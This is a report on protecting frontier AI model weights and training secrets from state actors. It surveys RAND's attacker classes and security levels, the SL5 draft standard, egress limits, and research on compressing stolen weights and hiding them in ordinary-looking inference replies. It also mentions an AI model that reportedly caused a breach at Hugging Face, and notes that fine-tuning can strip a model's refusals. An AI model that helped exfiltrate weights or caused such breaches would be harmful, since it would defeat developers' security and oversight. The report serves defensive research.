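# Protecting frontier AI model weights, training secrets and compute from foreign states

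## What could leak, and why it matters who gets it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Foreign governments could use what these companies hold for military purposes, for espionage, or to help their own AI industries. In the security literature, a "state actor" is a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for one. Most American writing on the subject focuses on China. The Gulf states are also a concern, because American companies are building large data centres there and Gulf governments run their own intelligence services.

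Four things can leak: the trained model, the know-how used to make it, the answers it gives to customers, and the use of the computers that train and run it. They leak by different routes, and a measure that protects one may do nothing for the others.

### Weights, insights, outputs and compute

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over a huge amount of text, until the model predicts that text well. Later training enables it to answer questions and carry out tasks. To run the model, a computer loads the weights, converts the user's request into numbers, and uses both to calculate a reply, one word or part of a word at a time.

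*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the weights as in effect a single computer file. Getting that file is functionally equivalent to training the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Hackers can copy it over a network, an employee with access can carry it out, and someone who can touch the machines can try to read it from them. A developer can't keep the file only in offline storage, because the computers that serve customers need copies of it.

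Know-how is harder to define. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, call it "algorithmic insights", which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some apply before or during training, such as the transformer (the design that underlies today's language models) and better ways of cleaning training data. Some apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model towards better ones. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or get better results from it.

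The same insight may exist in code, in a planning document and in a researcher's memory, so a spy who cannot reach the code can still target the researcher. A training system that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code is awkward to steal, but a trick that fits in a few sentences can be passed on in conversation. Very valuable ideas can be just as short. Participants in RAND's workshop observed that something as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or talk at a party. Outsiders can also infer a few insights from how the product behaves, without any spying.

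A model's owner sells its outputs. Customers never see the weights, but someone who collects enough outputs can use them to train another model, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA said that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Kelley's (2026) *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

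Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run models. The issue is who gets to use them, since, unlike with weights and training secrets, there is usually no secret to steal. A foreign state can buy chips, smuggle them, rent time on them over the internet, or take control of a data centre on its own soil. Governments regulate sales mainly through export licences, which permit an exporter to send a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, to a foreign buyer. Officials consider the chip, the destination, the buyer and the stated use, then refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions, for instance on who may use the chips afterwards. Licences are easiest to enforce at shipment. Once the chips are abroad, the conditions are only as effective as the government's ability to check them. Renting raises a separate legal question because no chip crosses a border.

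A data centre abroad that runs a frontier model combines these risks, because both the chips and a copy of the weights are under another government's jurisdiction. Much of the argument over data centres in the Gulf is about this.

### What a thief gains from weights and from insights

Whoever steals a model's weights can immediately run the model and adapt it with further training, without a research programme. An insight such as a better training method takes longer to use but may improve several later models, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge some insights to be more strategically valuable than any single model.

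They give human feedback as an example. A rival that had obtained the technique before its inventors published it would not have had a model to deploy, but it could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable. The advantage would have compounded with each generation.

Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain a year. At that rate, a developer two years behind on technique would need about nine times the compute for the same result, all else equal. These figures are averages across the field and don't show how much compute any one technique saves. RAND deliberately did not try to estimate the damage from particular thefts.

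The catch is that an insight does nothing by itself. Using a stolen training recipe takes compute, data and engineers good enough to carry it out. The Chinese developer DeepSeek illustrates both halves of this. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute, and RAND credits new techniques for at least part of that. But DeepSeek's much-repeated figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3 and left out the earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. (The case is evidence of what technique is worth. It is not evidence that DeepSeek stole any.)

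Who the thief is matters more for training secrets than for weights. China has AI companies and engineers who could use a training secret immediately, and its limited supply of advanced chips makes methods that save compute especially attractive. A government with no AI industry would gain little from the same secret unless it sold it or passed it to a better-equipped partner. It could still run a stolen model if it had enough chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

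Weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so a thief who steals weights may also get some of the training secrets. Both lose value over time. A stolen model gets no better unless the thief can improve it, and an insight loses its value once competitors discover it independently, which may take weeks or years. Having the weights is also not always as good as having the trained model. An earlier RAND report, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), says that weights would let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in "some (though not all) cases".

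### Why the safeguards stay behind

Developers try to stop their models from helping with things like cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some of the safeguards are separate from the model: software that screens requests and replies, checks on who holds an account, and staff who look for abuse and shut accounts down. These all operate on the developer's own systems, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without having to defeat them.

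The other part is in the weights, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. This training is copied with the file, but whoever has the file can train the model further, which can remove the refusals while leaving the abilities largely intact. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reported that no known safety training withstood this. It added that a sturdier method would not solve the problem, since people holding the weights could keep developing new ways to break it. The developer cannot update or recall the copy. An intruder might also take a version from before safety training, which would not have the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, warns that stolen weights may lack all of the developer's mitigations.

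An accident in July 2026 gave some idea of what a model can do when its safeguards against cyber operations are off. OpenAI said that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) concluded from the breach that models are getting better at complex cyber operations, particularly without those safeguards.

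It is less clear how much a state gains from having a model that doesn't refuse requests. A major intelligence service already employs skilled hackers and needs less instruction than a small criminal group. Its gain probably comes from the amount of work it could hand over to the model, and from privacy, since the developer wouldn't see its requests.

### Where the concern came from

RAND published an interim report on securing weights in 2023. The final version, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, followed in 2024 and set out the scales of attackers and defences that most later writing uses. According to *Certified Safe*, it concluded that current practices were insufficient and that even large investments might not keep out the best-resourced states.

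The idea reached a much wider audience through Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who released the book-length essay series "Situational Awareness" on 4 June 2024. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do knowledge work at least as well as people, was likely by 2027. According to the summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he expected such systems to then automate AI research and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. If he was right, a lead of even a few months could decide which country held military superiority, and a theft could erase that lead.

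His chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, accused the developers of measuring themselves against "random tech startups" when their opponent would be China's Ministry of State Security. He anticipated the reply that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then a leading model, would hardly matter, so the industry had a few years before it needed to guard the weights of an AGI. He answered that developers had to start preparing if AGI was coming in 2027. He thought training secrets needed protection sooner than the weights did, because developers were already working out the key techniques for AGI.

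Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind the 2027 date for AGI. *Against Aschenbrenner* objected to describing AI as a contest of national security, arguing that this helps create the dangerous contest it claims to describe and crowds out efforts to treat the danger as one that all of humanity shares. A later date would make the problem less urgent by giving developers longer to build defences, but RAND's doubts about stopping a determined state did not depend on the 2027 date.

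The next widely read treatment was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario published in April 2025 about an American company, "OpenBrain", and a Chinese one, "DeepCent". In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's weights, and OpenBrain gets very good security only towards the end of 2027. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement explaining the reasoning, Dean (2025) used RAND's security levels to rate the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately, since a company can be good at one and poor at the other. RAND's framework for insights, published in 2026, makes the same separation.

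By then the concern had spread beyond essayists. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needed. The panel ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. The panel was small, and several of the paper's contributors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The ranking reflects what specialists fear and does not measure how often thefts occur.

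### The public record

On thefts, the record is thin. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

The closest known case since then involves Fireworks AI, a California company that trains and runs models for other businesses. Hackers broke in twice in October 2026. The first time, they used stolen internal credentials. The second time, they broke into an outside cloud provider and went from there into Fireworks' development machines (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). Fireworks acknowledged in November that for a limited set of accounts the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). A Chinese news report, Yang Liang's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*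 (2026), specifies unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

That is a documented loss of weights, but very different from the one Aschenbrenner had in mind. Fireworks linked the earlier intrusion to a criminal group seeking money and, according to Claims Journal, gave no information about who was behind the later one. Nobody has publicly named a state. The models were probably modest too, since Fireworks (2026) describes its business as helping companies train and serve custom models, increasingly built on open ones, whose weights anyone can already download. No theft of a frontier developer's flagship weights is publicly known.

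That offers little comfort, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The owner may notice nothing, and a spy service has every reason to keep quiet. Even a victim that is looking for a theft can take a while to find it. In its first notice, on 9 October, Fireworks reported access to internal secrets and no sign that model data had leaked, according to Yang. It made its admission about models a month later, after outside investigators had examined the evidence.

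### What to do about it

Opinion divides roughly into three camps. The first, which includes Aschenbrenner, would lock down the developers and keep compute at home. *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives his view that American safety work will be mostly irrelevant if others steal an AGI's weights, and that natural gas could power the necessary data centres inside the United States. The second would build abroad with safeguards, because they think partner countries will get data centres from somebody and that American chips under American conditions are better than the alternative. The third regards leakage as largely unavoidable and would rely on speed, so that whatever leaks is soon out of date, or on openness, so that defenders everywhere have good models too. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued for openness after the July breach, saying that AI safety "won't be solved by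 any single company working in secret", though he was talking about safety in general, not foreign spies.

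## RAND's five security levels for model weights

A proposal to lock down AI developers, such as Aschenbrenner's, has to specify how much security they need and against which attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, May 2024) provides terms for both. It sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level should stop the attacker class with the same number.

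RAND's full report (2024) covers only the theft of weights, partly because weights are easier to protect than know-how. A frontier model takes up terabytes, which makes copying it easier to notice and prevent. Most people who work with a model also never need to read out the whole file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later made a parallel scale for training know-how.

### Five classes of attacker

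RAND defined each class by the size of a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals (an insider has fewer resources but more access) | Several months | Up to $1 million |
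| OC4 | Leading cyber power, standard operation | About 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top cyber power, top-priority operation | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

One country can run operations in more than one class. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A Chinese attempt on an American developer could fall into either class, depending on how much Beijing wanted the model.

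The budgets don't include what a state already has. A government team starts with hacking tools, access to communication lines and legal cover, so one more target costs it relatively little. Some of the most useful tools are zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's first author said that Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report newly found flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers.

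OC3 covers both a ten-person gang with a million dollars and a single disgruntled employee with a valid login. Nevo and colleagues grouped the two because robust protection against either requires a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

### How experts rated 38 ways in

RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Many are ordinary, such as guessing passwords. Some need a physical object, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Others work through people, by bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if several experts reported uses that were not public, or if most experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely.

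The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry, government and elsewhere, and collected estimates of how likely each class was to succeed with each vector. They then showed the experts draft scores, took corrections, and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. Some experts gave ranges or comments that could not be averaged, so the published scores are rough judgments of where opinion centred.

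These are seven of the 38. An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, and a side-channel attack uses a computer's physical behaviour, such as its electricity use, to reveal secret data.

| Way in | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
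| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND used the scores to assign defences to security levels. If a vector scored above 1 for an attacker class, defences against it went into the matching level, and the experts then adjusted the result. Planted job candidates, for example, first become a concern at SL4. Nine vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for a state. Nevo and colleagues put the number at eight in one place and about a dozen in another, which suggests the exercise was rough. For an OC5 operation, 20 of the 38 vectors get the top score, including all five that work through people.

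The experts assumed an average technology company with only SL1 security, plus whatever particular defence the attack has to beat, and counted one useful step towards the weights as success. Their estimates therefore don't give the probability that somebody steals a model. A theft usually needs several steps, which lowers the odds for a single operation, while repeated attempts raise them. An attack with a 30% chance of success would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time.

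The scores are least reliable for states. RAND reports that experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, and that they differed especially widely over side channels and how many zero-days a state holds. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND takes this as a reason to think the scores may be too low, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether some are too high.

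The scores also date from 2024. RAND measured attackers by their headcount and budget, but AI that can do skilled hacking may let ten people do what used to take many more. By May 2025, someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day vulnerability in the Linux kernel, as Thiergart (2025) noted in the conference talk *Security*.

The experts mostly assumed that a foreign state would copy the weights in secret. RAND expects companies to have a significantly harder time protecting weights at data centres in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations within their own borders.

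### Five levels of defence

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using a good cloud provider and following standard advice: logins that need a second proof of identity, access logs, regular software updates, and basic training for new staff. RAND considers this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers.

SL2 mostly means following good security practice without gaps. The developer keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them whenever it sends them over a network, tracks the copies, and has outsiders look for weaknesses. SL2 offers no protection against insiders, who are one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

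At SL3, the developer assumes that the attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee or through an employee's account. Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and elite outside teams test the defenses by trying to break in.

The company also cuts the number of people with access. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a chief executive who was 98% sure that each of 50 employees wouldn't leak the weights. If each person decides independently, the chance that at least one leaks them is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). With ten people, it falls to about 18%. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or unworkable.

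SL4 is meant to defend against standard operations by states. RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware for the most important protections. The developer isolates the stored weights, uses special hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and adopts confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted or sealed off from the machine's operator during processing. The security team needs experience with intelligence agencies and must be able to find zero-days itself. The developer also vets its investors and occasionally tests employees' integrity.

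At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers. Nobody gets near them unsupervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier, and the rules match those for the US government's Top Secret compartmented intelligence. The developer also takes advanced precautions against side channels. One attack on RSA, a common form of encryption, works because multiplying two numbers uses a different amount of electricity from squaring one. An eavesdropper who tracks the power supply can use that difference to work out the secret numbers. Adding electrical noise and time delays makes such measurements harder to use.

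The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so an attacker who breaks one still has to get through the others.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. Two and a half years later, security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to the *Financial Times*, cited by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

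### The SL5 Standard

RAND only outlined SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group started in March 2025, is turning the outline into detailed requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The task force's contributors include the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, though contributors don't necessarily agree with everything in the draft.

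The draft assumes RAND's OC5 attacker but covers more than the theft of weights, including protection for research secrets, data going into a model, and outputs that a rival could learn from, as well as defense against sabotage. It is meant mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it could more easily cut that model off from the internet.

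Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many entries in the catalogue have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires entrances with two sets of interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, and the overlay specifies every entry to and exit from a protected zone. Companies that already follow the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 adds. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, by the think tank FAI, recommends the same approach for AI data centres generally.

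The draft has 43 controls in 10 families. The largest families deal with communications between systems (11 controls) and with suppliers (nine). Most of the ordinary measures that SL5 also needs will come in later versions.

Everything runs on a network with no outside connections. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", the only places where computers may handle the weights of protected models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave. Researchers, or AI models running experiments, can test less carefully checked code in confined machines elsewhere on the network. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware caps how much data can leave the enclave.

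The first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff vetting because a company can't put them in place in six months. Protected zones must meet a suitable subset of the rules for SCIFs, the rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and shielding keeps electromagnetic signals in. Inside the enclaves, the racks for protected models need a further 100 decibels of shielding, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Builders should design such measures in from the start.

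Developers need to request security features for chips even earlier, years ahead, because chip makers have to include them before sending a design for manufacture. The draft calls for AI chips that keep the weights inaccessible even to an attacker who controls the computer around them. Thiergart and colleagues found current products inadequate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and manufacturers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

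The draft sets five sensitivity levels for staff. People at the upper levels go through interviews and reference checks, and those at the top level are screened again every 13 months. Only top-level staff may enter protected zones unescorted, and at least two must be present at all times. Before a company can rely on this system, it has to recruit investigators, learn what employment and privacy law permits, and screen its workforce. Even then, it can use only records that private employers may lawfully see. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such screening is enough against a top intelligence service or whether the government has to help.

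NIST, the US standards agency that maintains the catalogue, included Thiergart in the programme of a July workshop, which also listed a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" (NIST, 2026). It also invited comments until late September on its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

### A national sprint

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that companies won't reach that level by themselves. If a foreign state hid a back door in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime, so it has too little reason to pay for protection. A developer that did pay could fall behind competitors that didn't. He wants the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year programme covering five areas.

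Government specialists would help companies look for weaknesses in their code, which can run to billions of lines at leading developers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure code and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended.

The hardware work would include releasing some anti-tampering technology that the government has not shared. Officials would also trace where components come from and perhaps build a reserve of critical ones, modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

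Federal agencies would design background checks quick enough for companies that hire fast. This might require changes to employment law, and Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for such changes. Staff would also get a clear way to report threats and suspicious approaches.

Facilities are the most expensive part. The government would first pay for small pilot centres that run models but don't train them from scratch. It would then build full-scale SL5 data centres for tens of billions of dollars, own them, and operate them with private partners, much as it does with its national laboratories.

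The fifth area supports all the others. Every three months the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Intelligence agencies would share warnings with companies and speed up security clearances for key staff.

In late 2026, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that the U.S. government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions.

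### Can anything keep out a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation, while a few thought SL3 was enough against any attacker.

The pessimists can point to past breaches. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, hackers believed to work for Russian foreign intelligence hid a back door in a software company's updates, which about 18,000 organisations installed. The hackers chose more than 200 of these organisations for further attack, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had access for about 14 months before they were caught, according to Rodriguez and Harris' interview. American intelligence agencies have also suffered serious breaches, even though they work under the Top Secret rules that RAND includes in SL5.

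One reply is that RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", not all of them. Even the strongest states can mount only a few operations of that size, so a developer gains something by forcing them to use one. Thiergart thought that even defenders who started about three years late could certainly make attacks much more expensive.

Weights are also larger than most things that spies steal. The SolarWinds hackers stole emails and documents over the internet, but a thief at an SL5 site would have to move terabytes off a network with no internet connection. The size of the weights helps the defender, but training secrets and encryption keys are tiny and don't have this protection.

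Deterrence might prevent some attacks that defences can't stop. The specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked it first, but they also ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, so they evidently didn't think threats of retaliation would be enough on their own.

Nobody has built and tested an SL5 site, so nobody can show that SL5 would work, and the claim that nothing can work also goes beyond the evidence. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is the most detailed plan for running models securely, but it has not been built. The plan would divide a site into separate parts, link them with devices that let data flow in only one direction, and use mathematical proofs to check critical components.

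Some people also distrust the levels because they resemble a checklist. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) write that starting with threats and technical controls mainly helps engineers assess choices they have already made, while starting with the losses an owner must avoid can guide the design itself. A company could meet nearly every requirement and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server.

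RAND warned that detailed lists can distract organisations from their own needs, and it described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL5 Task Force is now writing such a standard. Under the current draft, a company's own security chief or site manager certifies its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may not give meaningful assurance.

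A list is more useful for spotting failure than for proving success. A developer that leaves weights on researchers' laptops hasn't reached SL2, however good its other defences are. To show that a site is secure, people have to try to break in, so RAND asks for tougher tests at each level and Nevo wants intelligence agencies to run them. A separate RAND study of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that security rules also need capable institutions, independent checks and enforcement. The objection is strong against companies that certify themselves and weaker where outsiders test the defences, although if a small team fails to break in, that doesn't show that a thousand people with a billion dollars would fail too.

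How much SL5 would hinder research is harder to estimate, and some of the best evidence comes from Thiergart, the Task Force's co-leader. She said that government clearances take too long for AI companies, that many of their technical staff are not American citizens, and that engineers don't want to move to the desert to be near a data centre. She expected strict compartmentalisation, which gives each person only the information their work requires, to reduce productivity too much. She also didn't know whether a company could keep serving a model at SL5.

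The draft standard deals with some of this by replacing clearances with the company's own vetting and allowing both secure offices in places such as San Francisco and quick experiments outside the enclaves. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across several sites might become impossible. Enclaves at different sites can't connect directly, so large amounts of data would have to travel on encrypted disks, perhaps once a day.

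Nevo proposes building the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, which should reassure anyone worried about slowing research today. But SL5 would still slow a developer's work once it was switched on, probably just as the developer was about to automate its own research and losing time to a competitor would matter most. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how large the slowdown would be. Nevo's pilot centres would provide some real figures for running models, but little evidence about training, because they wouldn't train new models from scratch.

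## Limits on data leaving the data centre

Because a frontier model takes up terabytes, a developer can slow a thief down with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the network in a given time. The limit can still help after an intruder has broken into the servers that hold the weights. Anthropic, which described its own limits as "preliminary" in May 2025, also uses them to detect theft. Unusually heavy outgoing traffic suggests that somebody is copying a model, and security systems can then block the traffic.

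### How long a theft takes

The basic calculation is a division:

time to steal the model = size of the file ÷ data that can leave unnoticed each day

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), would fill a 2,000-gigabyte file. If 50 gigabytes could leave the data centre unnoticed each day, stealing the file would take 40 days. Compressing it sixteenfold first, to 125 gigabytes, would cut that to two and a half days. If only 5 gigabytes could leave unnoticed each day, the theft would take 400 days, or 25 days with compression.

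A developer can't block all outgoing data, because it sells the model's outputs. Data centres that serve customers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). An intruder who controls a server can hide stolen data inside ordinary-looking replies, so the amount that can leave unnoticed depends on how much of the normal traffic can carry hidden data.

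Only automatic defences can stop a theft that finishes before people can react. If the theft takes weeks, a security team has time to find the leak and cut it off. If it takes years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time the thief has all of it. In the example, a theft that would take more than a month without compression could, with compression, start on a Friday evening and finish by Monday morning.

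Even 40 days may be too short to detect a theft. The SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for about 14 months, although copying a whole model should be easier to spot. For the theft of the 2,000-gigabyte file to take 14 months, a developer would have to keep the unnoticed outflow below about 5 gigabytes a day, or 0.3 gigabytes if the thief could compress the file sixteenfold.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, also accounted for detection. They assumed a fixed chance *p* of catching the intruder on any given day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* were 5%, the 40-day theft would succeed about 13% of the time and the compressed one about 88%. Brown and colleagues assumed only 0.1% a day, because they expected intruders to adjust their behaviour to stay hidden. At that rate even the 40-day theft succeeds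 96% of the time, so slowing a theft helps little if the developer is unlikely to detect it. The formula also doesn't account for faster transfers possibly being easier to detect.

### How far a model can shrink

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, commonly by a factor of two or four. If the developer in the example serves its model at 4 bits per parameter, the file on its servers is 500 gigabytes, and a thief could copy it out in 10 days without compressing it further.

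A thief can compress a model further than ordinary compression does, because the stolen file doesn't have to run fast and the thief can repair the model later with more training. In January 2026, Brown and colleagues reported how much further this lets a model shrink. They compressed and repaired two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B (about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters), then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

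| Model | Bits per parameter (originally 16) | Times smaller | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The paper's main claim is compression of 16 times or more with "minimal trade-offs". This claim is based on the second row, where the model shrank by a factor of nearly 14 and lost 1.6 points. The repair used one billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 0.01% of the original training data. A model with random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file had kept most of the original model's knowledge.

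It is less clear that a frontier model could be compressed with so little loss. Even in the second row, the model became noticeably worse at predicting text. Its average error rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, roughly the difference between choosing among 27 equally likely next tokens and choosing among 40. The larger model lost 22 points at a milder level of compression, but it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much, so we can't tell from the experiment whether its size or the shorter training caused the loss.

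Brown and colleagues suspect that bigger models are easier to compress. They found that Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, might shrink 160-fold. For that figure, they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals, and did not test whether the restored model still worked. They also did not test any model on long tasks such as writing software, and the ability to do such tasks is much of what makes current models worth stealing.

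They also estimated how long it would take to steal a model the size of GPT-4, which they put at 1.8 trillion parameters. If customers receive only text, their assumptions imply that a thief could secretly send out about 0.6 gigabytes a day, so stealing the full file would take more than 16 years, or about six months if it were compressed 32-fold. If customers also receive one image a day on average, the full file would take about four months and the compressed one under four days. The 32-fold figure favours the thief, since the small model had already lost 8 points when compressed 27.6-fold.

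In this estimate, adding images speeds up the theft about 51-fold, more than compression does. Unlike the thief's compression, the way the developer's systems are connected is under the developer's control. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send finished images and audio to customers. The link between them would then need to carry only text, so the developer could set a much lower limit on the data crossing it.

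### Changing or marking the weights

The same study tested three ways of protecting the weights themselves. In one, the researchers retrained a small model so that its weights had less in common with each other, but this made them only 3 to 10% harder to compress. In the earlier example, that would add at most six hours to the two-and-a-half-day theft.

Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces a thief copies on different days should not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could mathematically undo much of the change, and they got one layer of a model working again at little cost. Recovering a whole model at once was much harder, but they still concluded that the defence was insufficient by itself.

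The researchers preferred the third option, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer installed that copy. Adding one to a single layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after further training. They didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it or against the heavy compression they warn about. If a model is found elsewhere, a watermark can show that it is a stolen copy and which server it came from, which would help the developer fix the security weakness and go to court. It can't prevent the theft or identify the thief.

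### Checking the model's replies

A developer can also reduce the share of normal traffic that a thief can use to smuggle out data. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers that the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If a second, trusted server runs the same model with the same prompt and seed, it should choose almost exactly the same tokens. Differences may mean that somebody has tampered with the reply.

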